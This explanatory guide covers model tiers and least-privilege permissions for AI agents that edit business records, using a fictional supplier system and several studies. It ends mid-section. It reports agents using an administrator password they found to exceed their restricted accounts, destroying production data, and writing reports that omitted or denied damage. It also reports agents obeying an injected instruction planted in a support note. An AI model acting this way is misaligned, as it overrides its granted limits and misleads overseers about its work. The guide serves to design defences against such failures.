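# Choosing AI Models and Permissions for Agents That Change Records

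## Model tiers, agent roles and write permissions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by using tools, such as a database search, an email account or a form that updates a record. Organisations that run agents on their business data often split the work into several jobs, giving some a large, expensive model and others a small, cheap one. While the agents only answer questions, the choice of model depends mostly on price, speed and the quality of the answers. Once an agent can alter customer, supplier, patient or account data, its mistakes stay in the data after the conversation ends, and the choice of model becomes tied to the decision about what each agent may change.

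### How an agent changes a record

A language model produces text and cannot open a database, so every change an agent makes goes through ordinary software. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes the loop. The organisation's software sends the model the task and a list of tools, each with a schema of the fields it takes. To use a tool, the model returns a structured request instead of a final answer. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input for it. The software runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which may then request another tool. The loop ends when the model gives its final answer or stops for another reason, such as reaching a length limit or refusing.

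Suppose a supplier has a new phone number. The model requests the contact-update tool, with the supplier number and the new phone number as input. The stored number changes only when the software runs the database command, and the model then receives a confirmation. A wrong change is therefore prevented if the model never requests it or if the software refuses to run it. A better model may request fewer wrong changes, but whether the software refuses one depends on how the organisation has set it up.

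Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers define and run themselves, so a company normally controls whether a requested change to its own records is carried out. Anthropic also supplies a helper library that handles the tool-call loop automatically. If a developer uses it without adding checks, the system makes every change the model requests unless the database rejects it.

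A *read action* fetches data without changing it. A *write action* is a tool call that creates, changes or deletes something outside the conversation, such as editing a field or sending an email. An *agent role* is one job in an agent system, such as planning, reading, matching or updating, with its own model, instructions and tools.

The software runs a role's tool calls under an identity, typically an account with its own login. The role's *granted permissions* are the operations the organisation means to allow that identity. *Least privilege* means granting only the operations the role needs for its task. For example, a role that reads invoices needs to open invoice files, but if it runs under the accounts department's login, it can also do everything else that login allows.

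### What separates one tier from another

A *model tier* is a model's place in a provider's range by ability and price. These were the list prices of three providers in late November 2026, in US dollars per million tokens (a token is a piece of text of about four characters, on the rough estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*):

| Provider | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
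| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | from $0.10 | from $0.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $2 ($4 from 1 December) | $10 ($20 from 1 December) |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 |
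| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 |

The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Models overview*. The GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 figures come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' price pages. OpenAI published the Terra and Luna rates before GPT-6.2 came out, and its *Flagship models* lists both alongside the new models.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the top model in the table costs 80 times as much per token as the bottom one. The most expensive Gemini 4 model costs less than three times as much as the least expensive, even at Carbon's December price. Until then, Carbon is cheaper than Neon, the tier below it, although Google calls Carbon its most capable reasoning model. List prices are also not the full cost. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Simon Willison (2026) noted that Haiku's rate rises fivefold above 100,000 tokens and that the same long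 prompt uses about 1.25 times as many tokens in the new model as in Haiku 4.5.

Providers describe the tiers by the work they suit. Anthropic recommends Fable for demanding reasoning and long-running agent work, and Haiku for high-volume jobs such as classification, extraction and routing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) adds database queries and live customer support to Haiku's uses. All four Claude models in the table accept up to a million tokens of text at once and can use tools. A model's tier doesn't limit what it can change, so Haiku can request the same write as Fable, through the same tool and with the same effect on the record.

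### Tier, size and reliability on a job

Small size, low price and a tendency to make errors are separate properties, and fairly often a model has one without the others. People often say "small model" when they mean "cheap model", and then assume that small or cheap models are error-prone.

Strictly, a model's size is its parameter count, the number of values it learned in training. Anthropic's overview gives prices and length limits for its models but no parameter counts, so a buyer cannot rank them by size. Where a count is public, it can be a poor guide to price. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion are active, and TecAdmin lists it at $1.50 for input and $4.50 for output. Its output price is lower than that of Hydrogen, the least expensive Gemini 4 model.

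*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by NVIDIA researchers, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough there to serve one user's agents. In 2025 that meant most models under 10 billion parameters. (A cheap tier such as Haiku may not be small by this definition; its size isn't public.) The paper argues that "capability — not the parameter count — is the binding constraint", and cites xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Salesforce model that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling. It also presents the opposing view that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation at any given language task. The Salesforce result doesn't really refute that view, since it compares a model known for one skill with generalists, but it does show that a buyer can't judge reliability on a narrow job by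 parameter count. The paper is advocacy, though, and it treats tool calling as a sign that a model communicates correctly with the tool's code, which doesn't prevent a perfectly formed request from changing the wrong supplier's record.

Tier is a better guide than size, but the gap between two tiers depends on the job. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* reports that, on Anthropic's own benchmarks, Haiku 5.5 scored 72.4% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, against 83.9% for Sonnet 5.5, a gap of about 12 points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the scores were 39.2% and 70.6%, a gap of about 31 points. Effort settings also affect scores. Webmasto's *Claude Haiku 5.5 tanıtıldı, fiyatı Haiku 4.5'in onda birine indi* (2026) relays a VentureBeat report that Haiku needed its maximum effort setting to reach 39.2% and scored about 20% at the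 default.

The performance of models in the same tier also changes between releases. Haiku 4.5, released a year earlier, scored 15.7% on that OSWorld test and zero on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (June 2026) describes the new middle-tier model as close in performance to Opus 4.8 at a lower price. A tier ranks a model only against others from the same provider. Google places Neon in the middle of its range, yet Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* reports that it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score, against 59 for the more expensive Opus 5.5. Anthropic's own results put Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, 53.9% to 51.4%, at no more than half of Fable's price.

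A model can be good at a task and still be unreliable because it does things nobody asked for. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that Haiku 4.5, then its smallest current model, had a significantly lower rate of misaligned behaviour than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 in its automated assessment. This was one company's test of models it has since replaced, so it is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a more expensive model isn't always better behaved.

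### Why a wrong write is worse than a wrong answer

An agent's wrong write is harder to notice than a wrong answer, because somebody reads the answer, while the write sits in a table among thousands of correct entries that look like it. If nobody finds the errors, a role that makes 400 updates a day and gets 99% of them right adds four wrong records a day, or 80 in a month of 20 working days.

Later steps then treat the entry as fact. For example, a company's clerks may confirm every change of bank account by calling the supplier on the number in its record. If an agent has stored a wrong number, or one that a fraudster supplied, the clerk will follow the procedure and still reach the wrong person. An agent with no access to bank details can therefore weaken the company's defence against payment fraud by changing a field that looks harmless.

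Some writes are also hard to undo. How hard depends partly on whether the system kept the old value, and partly on whether anything outside the system has acted on the new one, such as a bank moving the money or a customer reading the email. Agents have already deleted production data at real companies.

Since writes differ so much in what it takes to undo them, it helps to sort them into four classes:

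- A draft for approval. The agent stores a proposal, and the live record stays as it is until someone with the authority accepts it. Discarding the draft undoes the write completely.
- A reversible change to one record. The change takes effect at once, but the system keeps the old value and a person can restore it quickly.
- A bulk or hard-to-reverse change. It either touches many records together or leaves them in a state that someone must reconstruct by hand.
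- An irreversible change, or one that alters access rights. Permanent deletions and outgoing payments are irreversible. Changes to access rights belong with them because an agent that can widen permissions, its own or another's, can go on to make every other kind of change, and withdrawing the rights later does not undo what happened in between.

An operation's class also depends on the system around it. Overwriting a phone number is hard to reverse unless the database keeps a history. Volume matters too, because a tool that edits one record per call still produces a bulk change if an agent calls it 5,000 times in a night.

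### A supplier-records system with six roles

The following example is fictional and recurs in later sections. A manufacturer keeps records of several thousand suppliers' names, tax numbers, contact details, bank accounts, and invoices. Invoices and emails arrive daily, some with new details, and six agent roles keep the records up to date.

| Role | Reads | Writes | Class of write |
|---|---|---|---|
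| Planner | Incoming tasks and the other roles' results | Nothing in the records; it assigns tasks to the other roles | None |
| Invoice reader | Invoices and emails from outside the company | A draft invoice entry, which a clerk approves | Draft for approval |
| Record matcher | The details taken from the invoice, and the supplier records | Nothing; it returns a supplier number or "no match" | None |
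| Contact-detail updater | One supplier's record and the new details | Phone, email and postal address, with the old values kept | Reversible change to one record |
| Bank-detail changer | One supplier's record and the request for a change | The account that the next payment run will use | Irreversible change |
| Duplicate merger | Pairs of records that may be the same supplier | One combined record; it moves the invoices across and removes the other record | Bulk or hard-to-reverse change |

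The bank-detail changer can cause a lasting loss, even though a clerk can restore an old account number in seconds. The payment run pays whatever account is on file, and the company may never recover money sent to a stranger. The record matcher can also cause harm, although it writes nothing. If it confuses two suppliers with similar names, the contact-detail updater will enter the right details in the wrong supplier's record.

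The usual advice on choosing models would rank these roles by difficulty. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5, then moving up for more complex work and down for less demanding tasks. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTCOST02-BP01 Architect tiered model selection for cost-performance optimization* gives a more detailed procedure, which scores each request on its length, structure, number of constraints and depth of reasoning, but not on what the request can change, then sends it to the cheapest model that does such work acceptably.

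Under that scoring, the bank-detail changer would probably get the cheapest model, because its input is short and structured and copying an account number takes little reasoning. The planner would get the most expensive model, even though it writes nothing to the records. These assignments make sense for saving money, but they don't account for what happens when the bank-detail changer is wrong. The company could give that role a stronger model, or keep the cheap one and let it only draft changes, which would take some of a clerk's time. Model tier and permissions are separate settings, so the company has to decide how one should depend on the other.

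## Limiting what each role can change

Permissions are easier to reason about than models because software enforces them no matter which model requests the write. A company that sets permissions first also knows how much harm a role's mistakes could do, which helps it choose a model for that role. The first step is to find out what each role can already do, which is often more than anyone intended.

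### Listing a role's effective permissions

A role's *effective permissions* are everything it can do, including through credentials and other agents it can reach. To list them, a company has to check the identity the role runs under, the tools it has inherited, the passwords and keys it can read, and the agents it can instruct.

An agent often acts under a person's identity. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the maker of an agent can connect a tool with their own login, and everyone who uses the agent then acts through that login. Microsoft warns that a user might "perform actions that only the maker's account is permitted to do", but allows this setup by default. An administrator can require each user to sign in instead, but then agents that run on a schedule fail because nobody is there to sign in. A company that runs scheduled agents therefore needs a separate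 account for each role. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) also worry that an agent built by someone with high clearance can grant access to an agent with less.

Even a dedicated credential can be too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises the open issues in one code repository. It needs two read-only tools on that repository, but its access token also lets it use every other tool and reach every other repository.

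Agents can also receive tools by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can hand parts of a job to helpers called subagents. A file defines each subagent, with separate fields for its model and its tools. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent whose file leaves out the tool fields inherits every tool available to subagents. The same default applies to agents that organisations build with Anthropic's software kit. Someone who sets the model field to Haiku to save money, but leaves out the tool fields, gets a cheap model with the full set of tools.

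The actions a role can take through other agents are the hardest to list. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent that has it, which accepts the request as legitimate. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents are prone to it because the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. A valid login therefore doesn't show that anyone authorised the particular change.

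A worker can also influence the agent that gave it the task, because the content it returns may contain instructions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore treats any communication path between two agents as two-way. Taken literally, this would mean treating every role in a connected system as if it had the permissions of all the others. That is too pessimistic for planning, because how much one role can influence another depends on what it can send. For example, a record matcher that can return only a supplier number or "no match" cannot pass on a fraudster's instructions, although it can still return the wrong number.

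Suppose the manufacturer in the supplier example gives each of its six roles a separate login and tool list. The roles can still cause changes that they cannot make themselves:

| Role | Writes it can make | What it can cause through others |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | None | Any write in the system, since it assigns the tasks |
| Invoice reader | Draft invoice entries | Contact and bank changes, if its extracted details go on to those roles |
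| Record matcher | None | A correct change to the wrong supplier's record |
| Contact-detail updater | Phone, email, postal address | A payment to a fraudster, if a clerk calls the stored number to confirm an account |
| Bank-detail changer | Account for the next payment run | An outgoing payment |
| Duplicate merger | Combined supplier records | Payment of the moved invoices to the surviving record's account |

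Reviewing permissions one at a time reveals little wrong with the left-hand entries. The company finds most of the risk by following each role's output to where someone or something acts on it.

### An experiment with restricted database accounts

A database can block certain commands from an agent's account. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how much damage such restrictions prevent. They registered their hypotheses and decision rules in October 2026, before the main run, and reported the results in November.

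The test data described a fictional shop, with a production area and a staging area for trying things out. One in 50 production records carried a legal-hold mark. After each run, software compared the database with its earlier state and checked whether any marked record had disappeared or changed beyond what the task called for. A loss counted as permanent if the database's own undo features could not reverse it.

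In the first part, which used no model, the researchers ran scripts of 22 typical mistakes on four relational databases (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite). With the default account and no backup, the mistakes did almost exactly the same permanent damage on all four. The exception was dropping a table inside a transaction, which is a group of commands that the database can cancel together. Cancelling the transaction restored the table on PostgreSQL and SQLite but not on MySQL or MariaDB.

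They then reran the scripts with a least-privilege account set up following each vendor's guidance and, separately, with a filter that blocked commands matching dangerous patterns. SQLite has no user accounts, so the comparison covers the other three databases.

| Scripted mistake | Cases | Prevented by the least-privilege account | Prevented by the stronger filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or similar objects | 12 | 100% | 100% |
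| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 100% | 67% |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 25% | 50% |
| Updating many rows | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Running a staging clean-up on production | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Commands written to evade the filter | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The restricted account could not drop a table or alter its structure, but it could still update and delete rows, because the vendors' guidance assumes that an application needs to. For an agent that edits records, the 0% for mass updates is the most worrying result, because an account with permission to update any supplier can also update all of them. The filter's perfect score on mass updates is weak evidence, since the same people wrote both the filter and the mistakes in the same week.

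The second part tested live agents in 9,468 trials on nine database engines. The agents used six small models with public weights. Five had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the sixth had 35 billion but used only about 3 billion at a time. The agents could run any command the account allowed. They received ordinary-sounding requests, such as clearing out staging, freeing disk space or fixing a failing report, and the prompt contained no warning about the hazards.

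The main comparison used four of the models and 432 trials per engine and account type. These are the shares of trials that permanently lost original rows:

| Engine | Default account | Least-privilege account |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 11.1% | 0% |
| MySQL | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 6.2% | No accounts |
| PostgreSQL | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Kafka | 3.2% | 0% |
| OpenSearch | 3.2% | 3.0% |
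| MongoDB | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% |

The restricted account prevented losses when it blocked the operation that caused them. On Valkey, 42 of the 48 losses came from agents that set out to clear staging and emptied production as well. The restricted account could not run the commands that empty a whole database, so those losses stopped. The researchers' layout had made this mistake easier, because every connection opened in the production data. On Kafka, 12 of the 14 losses came from deleting records or whole topics, Kafka's equivalent of tables, and the restricted account allowed neither. The other two came from a kind of write that it still allowed, so it was partly luck that the restricted account had no losses on Kafka.

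On PostgreSQL, the restricted account did not prevent the most common cause of loss. Of the 21 losses with the default account, 11 came from *prompt injection*, meaning instructions placed in data an agent reads so that it acts for someone other than its user. The agent's task was to summarise recent support notes, and one note contained an instruction for automated assistants to delete every cancelled order first. The restricted account could still delete rows, and the injection caused 11 losses there too. When the restrictions stopped agents from dropping or emptying a table to free disk space, they sometimes deleted its rows instead, in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

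The injection rates also depended on whether the agent found the note. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite and ClickHouse, agents that read the note obeyed it 35% to 48% of the time. On Kafka, no agent read it in 72 trials, so none obeyed it. A low rate in such a test may only mean that the model struggled to read the data.

The restricted accounts look better on the planned measure than in the table. That measure also counted losses from a backup copy of the orders table in the same database, and on it PostgreSQL's loss fell from 13.7% to 5.1%. But 215 of the 392 losses with default accounts affected only the copy. In 154 of those 215, the agent had followed a request to remove everything except a list of named tables, which did not include the backup. Kaya and colleagues added the count of original rows after seeing the first results, so it is exploratory, but it is closer to what a company would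 want to know.

Where the models could do ordinary work at all, the restrictions reduced it only a little. Success on simple reads and edits fell by at most 9 percentage points, and no engine's drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### How much the model mattered

Kaya and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen model on the same tasks. With default accounts, the 4-billion-parameter model permanently lost protected rows in 12.0% of trials, the 9-billion model in 10.8% and the 35-billion model in 12.7%, counting the backup copy. With restricted accounts, on the eight engines that have them, the rates were 3.8%, 1.4% and 3.1%. The largest model passed 83% of simple MongoDB tasks, against 4% to 17% for the others, but it lost no less data. The comparison used only one random seed, the starting value for a model's random choices, so the small differences between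 sizes are not meaningful. The results give no evidence that moving from 4 to 35 billion parameters would have made the agents safe.

The choice of model did matter, but model size doesn't explain the differences. Among the four main models, the loss with default accounts ranged from 3.0% for Granite-4.1-8B to 16.8% for Gemma-4-12B. Granite also had the lowest success rate on simple tasks on all five engines that every main model could operate, so its loss may be low partly because it got less done. In the MySQL tasks with hazards, the two more competent models lost protected rows in 28% of trials, compared with 7% for the two less competent ones.

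Agents also destroyed data on systems they used poorly. No main model passed half of the simple tasks on Kafka or Valkey, yet the agents permanently lost protected rows in 17% of the hazardous trials on Kafka and 19% of those on Valkey. An agent can empty a database with one short command, without knowing what is in it.

Some agents also used an administrator's password to exceed their own account's limits. Kaya and colleagues had stored the password in a settings table. In 4,032 trials with restricted accounts, it appeared in a tool's output 106 times, and the agent used it in 24 of those cases, nearly always after the database had refused a request. Most of these agents used it to change a table's structure as the task required, but two of the cases ended in permanent loss. All 24 uses came from two of the four models. The other two models saw the password only twice between them, which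 is too few times to show that they wouldn't use it. The researchers counted these uses afterwards. Their planned test of this behaviour recorded none in 288 trials, because the agents never found the password in that task.

An administrator's password in a readable table therefore belongs on the list of a role's effective permissions, even if its instructions never mention it.

The agents did not reliably report the damage. In 149 of the 739 trials with damage (20%), the agent left no usable account of it. Most of these agents ran out of turns before reporting, but at least 26 wrote reports that omitted or denied the change. Both counts are lower bounds, because the researchers reread only the reports their software had flagged.

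These percentages may not hold for a company's own system. The study used compressed versions of small models on one laptop and tested no frontier model or commercial agent, and its tasks deliberately included hazards. Each engine had only about a dozen distinct tasks, and no engine's reduction in original-row loss is statistically significant when each task counts as one observation. The team also builds LibreDB Studio, a free database tool, alongside a commercial product, and it discloses that it funded the study itself. I expect the mechanism to transfer better than the rates, because a database can block a command whichever model sends it.

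### Limits that hold for any model

The agents in that study could send any command their account allowed. An organisation can allow much less by giving a role narrow tools instead of free use of SQL, the language for querying and changing relational databases. For example, the contact-detail updater's tool could accept only a phone number, an email address and a postal address. The software puts them into a fixed command that changes one record, and takes the supplier number from the record matcher's result, so the updater cannot pick another supplier. The role's account should have the same limits, with the right to update only those three columns and no right to delete rows, in case the updater reaches the database without going through the tool.

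Narrow tools can also keep passwords away from the model. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a custodian, a separate program that holds the credentials, checks that the agent has permission and carries out the matching operation. The survey also covers signed credentials that an agent can pass to another agent only with equal or smaller rights. A model may still choose which rights to pass on, but the signature stops a later agent from widening them.

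Permissions can expire, too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, reversible work and access to sensitive systems that lasts only as long as the task. The bank-detail changer could then write only while a specific supplier's change request was open, and only to that supplier's record. Surapani and colleagues likewise recommend checking every tool call instead of trusting a login granted at the start, though they count enforcement at the tool call among the main unsolved problems.

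#### Rules inside the database

A *constraint* is a rule that the database checks on every write, whoever sends it. Most databases can require a value to be present, to be unique within a table, to be consistent with other values in the same row, or to refer to an existing record. In the supplier system, a uniqueness rule would block a second record with the same tax number. A rule linking invoices to suppliers would stop the duplicate merger from removing a supplier record before moving its invoices.

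Companies often enforce such rules in their applications, so an agent that writes SQL directly bypasses them. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) tested whether models would make up for the missing enforcement. They used six rules that a university database did not enforce, such as unique email addresses across students and staff, and a limit of five advisees per instructor. For each rule, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra five times to write the SQL for one specific change.

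When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 answers contained a check. It is hardly fair to expect a model to guess a limit of five advisees, but an agent that sees only the table definitions is in the same position. When the prompt stated all six rules, the answers varied:

- 40 added a condition that made the command do nothing if the change would break the rule. The database gives no error in that case, so an agent that doesn't look at the number of changed rows may report success.
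- 15 ran a check first and raised an error if it failed.
- 4 had no check, and one answer was empty.

A check in the agent's SQL can fail even when the model writes it sensibly. Suppose two agents add a supplier with the same tax number at the same moment. Each looks for the number, finds nothing because the other has not finished, and adds its record. Only one of the 60 answers used PostgreSQL's general protection against this, which makes simultaneous changes behave as if they ran one after another and retries those that conflict. Kalumin and Deshpande read the SQL but did not run it, and they are arguing for their own database extension. But both models were much more capable in general than models in the size range covered by the database-damage study, and stating the rules still didn't produce reliable checks.

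Rules that span several tables are harder to enforce. A company can write triggers, which are small programs that run on each change, but triggers have the same timing problem unless they also lock the data. For these rules, it may be simpler to send every write through one narrow tool that locks the data correctly.

#### Caps on volume

An agent with narrow tools can still make bulk changes one call at a time, so each role also needs a cap on how many changes it can make. If the contact-detail updater normally makes 400 changes a day, the software could stop it at 500 and alert someone. The software has to count all changes made by the role's account across conversations, because the planner can start the updater any number of times. A cap limits a runaway job but doesn't catch the few wrong changes in a normal day.

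#### Delayed deletion and backups

In the database-damage study, undo features reversed most of the damage on two database engines. With default accounts, agents destroyed protected rows in 15.7% of trials on ClickHouse and 14.4% on Cassandra, among the highest rates of the nine engines. After recovery, the rates of permanent loss were 3.9% and zero. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds. The researchers added this recovery test after seeing their first results, and ran it seconds after the damage. A company that found the mistake the next morning would be too late to restore a dropped ClickHouse table this way.

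The supplier system could delay deletions. The merger would mark a record as removed, and a separate job that no agent can start would delete it after 30 days. At least one hosting provider began delaying deletions after an agent deleted a customer's production data.

These features help less with edited values. Agents destroyed protected rows in 83 trials on Cassandra, counting both accounts. Only one of these losses was permanent, and it came from an update, for which Cassandra takes no snapshot. An agent that edits records therefore needs a history table that stores each old value, when it was replaced, and which role replaced it.

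Backups can restore data that the history can't. In the scripted part of the study, each vendor's minimum backup setup recovered every protected row on all four relational databases. Without a backup, the same mistakes had caused 68 permanent losses. Kaya and colleagues see this as a check that the setups work, since they took the backup just before the mistake and no genuine changes came in between. In a working company, restoring a plain copy of the data would also erase every correct change made since the copy. To keep those changes, the company needs a log that it can replay up to the moment before the mistake. On MySQL and MariaDB, the restore left in place an administrator account that one of the scripted mistakes had created, so someone has to check the accounts separately.

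The backup must also be in a separate system under a separate login, so that the agent can't access it. In the study, agents destroyed the copy of the orders table most often, because it was stored beside the live data and their account could drop it.

#### Comparing the data before and after

Since agents often failed to report damage, the company should find changes by comparing earlier and later versions of the data. A nightly job could list every changed field with its old value, new value and the role that changed it, then match each change to an assigned task. A person would review any change that matches no task or affects fields outside the task.

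The comparison should cover every row, because a company that checks only a sample of its records can miss deletions elsewhere. In 19 of 612 trials of the study's task to fix a failing report, agents deleted unmarked production orders but left the marked ones untouched, so checking only the marked orders did not reveal the damage.

### Wrong changes that still pass

With all of these limits in place, the manufacturer's system would handle typical mistakes as follows:

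| Wrong change | Result |
|---|---|
| The contact-detail updater tries to change a bank account | Refused, because neither its tool nor its account can write that field |
| The contact-detail updater starts rewriting thousands of records | Stopped at the daily cap, and the history restores the old values |
| The bank-detail changer mistypes an account number | Usually refused, if the number format includes check digits |
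| The duplicate merger combines suppliers with different tax numbers | Refused by a rule in the merge tool |
| The duplicate merger combines two suppliers, one without a tax number | Passes, and the company has 30 days to reverse it |
| The contact-detail updater stores a correct phone number for the wrong supplier | Passes |
| The bank-detail changer enters a fraudster's valid account | Passes |

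The fraudster's account passes because the write looks normal. The right role changes one field of one record while a request is open, the number has the correct format, and the comparison finds a matching task. The database can't catch the fraud because it doesn't store who owns the account. Where banks offer a service that compares an account with its holder's name, the tool can call it before writing, although a fraudster may have opened the account under a similar name.

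Tighter limits on the updater would not keep a phone number out of the wrong record either, because that mistake is the matcher's.

The company can still reduce the *possible damage*, which is the worst change a role's effective permissions allow after accounting for what can be undone. If the payment run skips any account less than five working days old, the company loses no money to a wrong account during that time and can use it to check with the supplier through a contact it already trusts. The company cannot use permissions to tell whether the request was genuine, so it has to rely on the model's judgement or have a clerk approve the change.

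## Dividing work between larger and smaller models

When permissions can't stop a wrong change, much depends on the judgement of the model that requests the write. In a system with several models, this is often not the most capable one. Developers divide the work in several ways, giving the write tools to different models.

| Layout | Stronger model's job | Cheaper model's job | Who makes the write |
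|---|---|---|---|
| Large orchestrator, smaller workers | Plans, delegates and reviews results | Carries out the parts | Usually the cheaper model |
| Small executor, large advisor | Advises when asked | Does the whole task | The cheaper model |
| Fixed model for each kind of call | The calls assigned to it | The calls assigned to it | Whichever model has the writing role |
| Router or cascade | Requests that look hard, or that the cheaper model couldn't handle | Everything else | Either |
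| Small trained orchestrator | Solves parts of the problem on request | Plans and chooses which models and tools to call | The small model, if it holds the database tools |

### A large planner with smaller workers

In an *orchestrator and workers* layout, one model plans and delegates, and other models carry out the tasks. Suppose an email says that a supplier has moved office. The orchestrator assigns one worker to find the supplier's record and another to update the address, then reads their reports. If the workers run on a cheaper model, that model sends the request that changes the address. The orchestrator can detect the change only afterwards, from the worker's report or, if it can read the record, from the record itself.

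Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early version of the system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers. The lead agent wrote a plan and started several workers, which searched in parallel and returned their findings. The lead agent then decided whether to search further, and a separate agent added the citations. On Anthropic's internal research test, this system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%.

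That result is weak evidence on whether cheaper workers are good enough, because Anthropic compared the team with one agent, not with a team of Opus 4 workers. The team also probably did much more searching than the single agent. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

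The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports a newer comparison in which Fable 5 planned the work and Sonnet 5 agents carried it out. This setup reached 96% of Fable 5's performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. OpenAI offers a similar setup. According to Arize's *How cheap models changed multi-agent economics*, GPT-5.6's ultra setting coordinated four agents by default, and a test feature let developers choose the model for each role.

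The workers in both Anthropic results only searched and did not change any records. An orchestrator can discard a bad search result, but a bad write has already changed the record by the time the orchestrator sees it.

Claude Code's `opusplan` setting separates planning from writing even more sharply. Opus works while the user is in planning mode, and Sonnet then carries out the plan. If Sonnet finds something during an edit that the plan didn't cover, it has to decide what to do without Opus.

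### A small executor that asks a large advisor

Anthropic introduced the reverse arrangement in April 2026. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), Sonnet or Haiku does the whole task as the executor and consults Opus when it meets a decision it can't reasonably make. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* explains the steps:

1. The executor requests the advisor tool, just as it would request a database search.
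2. Anthropic's servers send the advisor the full transcript, including the instructions, the tool definitions and the results so far.
3. The advisor returns its guidance, which may be a plan, a correction or a signal to stop.
4. The executor continues the task with that advice.

The advisor has no tools, so it can't look anything up, and the cheaper executor model makes every change to the records. If the executor has opened the wrong supplier's record and never searched for others with similar names, the transcript may contain nothing that reveals the mistake to the advisor.

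Anthropic's published results are good for the price:

| Executor and advisor | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual, 300 coding problems in nine languages, five trials | 2.7 percentage points above Sonnet alone, at 11.9% lower cost |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp, 1,266 problems, one attempt each | 41.2%, against 19.7% for Haiku alone |
| Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 | SWE-bench Pro, a coding test | About 92% of Fable 5's performance at 63% of the cost |

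The last row comes from The Decoder, which also reports that Sonnet called Fable about once per task. In the first row, Sonnet used adaptive thinking when it ran without an advisor. The advised run had thinking turned off and used a system prompt that Anthropic recommends for coding, so some of the saving may come from the thinking setting. The agents searched the web on BrowseComp and edited files on the coding tests, but none of these tests changed live business records.

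An advisor also doesn't approve anything. The executor decides when to ask, and it may not ask when it should. In an internal test, Anthropic added a short reminder to consult the advisor if Haiku hadn't done so by its second turn, which raised Haiku's pass rate by about 7 percentage points. The reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet. On tasks where the executor would normally have waited until turn 7 or later, an early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the executor asked before it had read enough.

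If the advisor is overloaded or times out, the executor receives an error and continues without advice. Anthropic's Claude Code guide, *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, says that when Anthropic's servers refuse a particular pair of models, Claude Code resends the request without the advisor and shows the user no error. This keeps a coding session going, but a company that relied on the advisor to check bank-account changes would be making them unchecked.

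The company's own software can enforce the check instead. It can hold a request to change a bank account, send the evidence and the proposed change to a stronger model in a separate call, and run the change only if that model approves. Looking for the advisor's reply in the transcript is less useful. With some advisors, including Opus 5, Anthropic encrypts the advice, so the software can detect that the advisor replied but not whether it objected. Opus 4.8 returns its advice as readable text.

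A separate call also lets the company give the checking model read access to the supplier records, which the advisor doesn't have. Separate calls cost more than occasional advice, but a company might need them only for the few roles whose mistakes are hard to undo.

### Keeping edits for a stronger model

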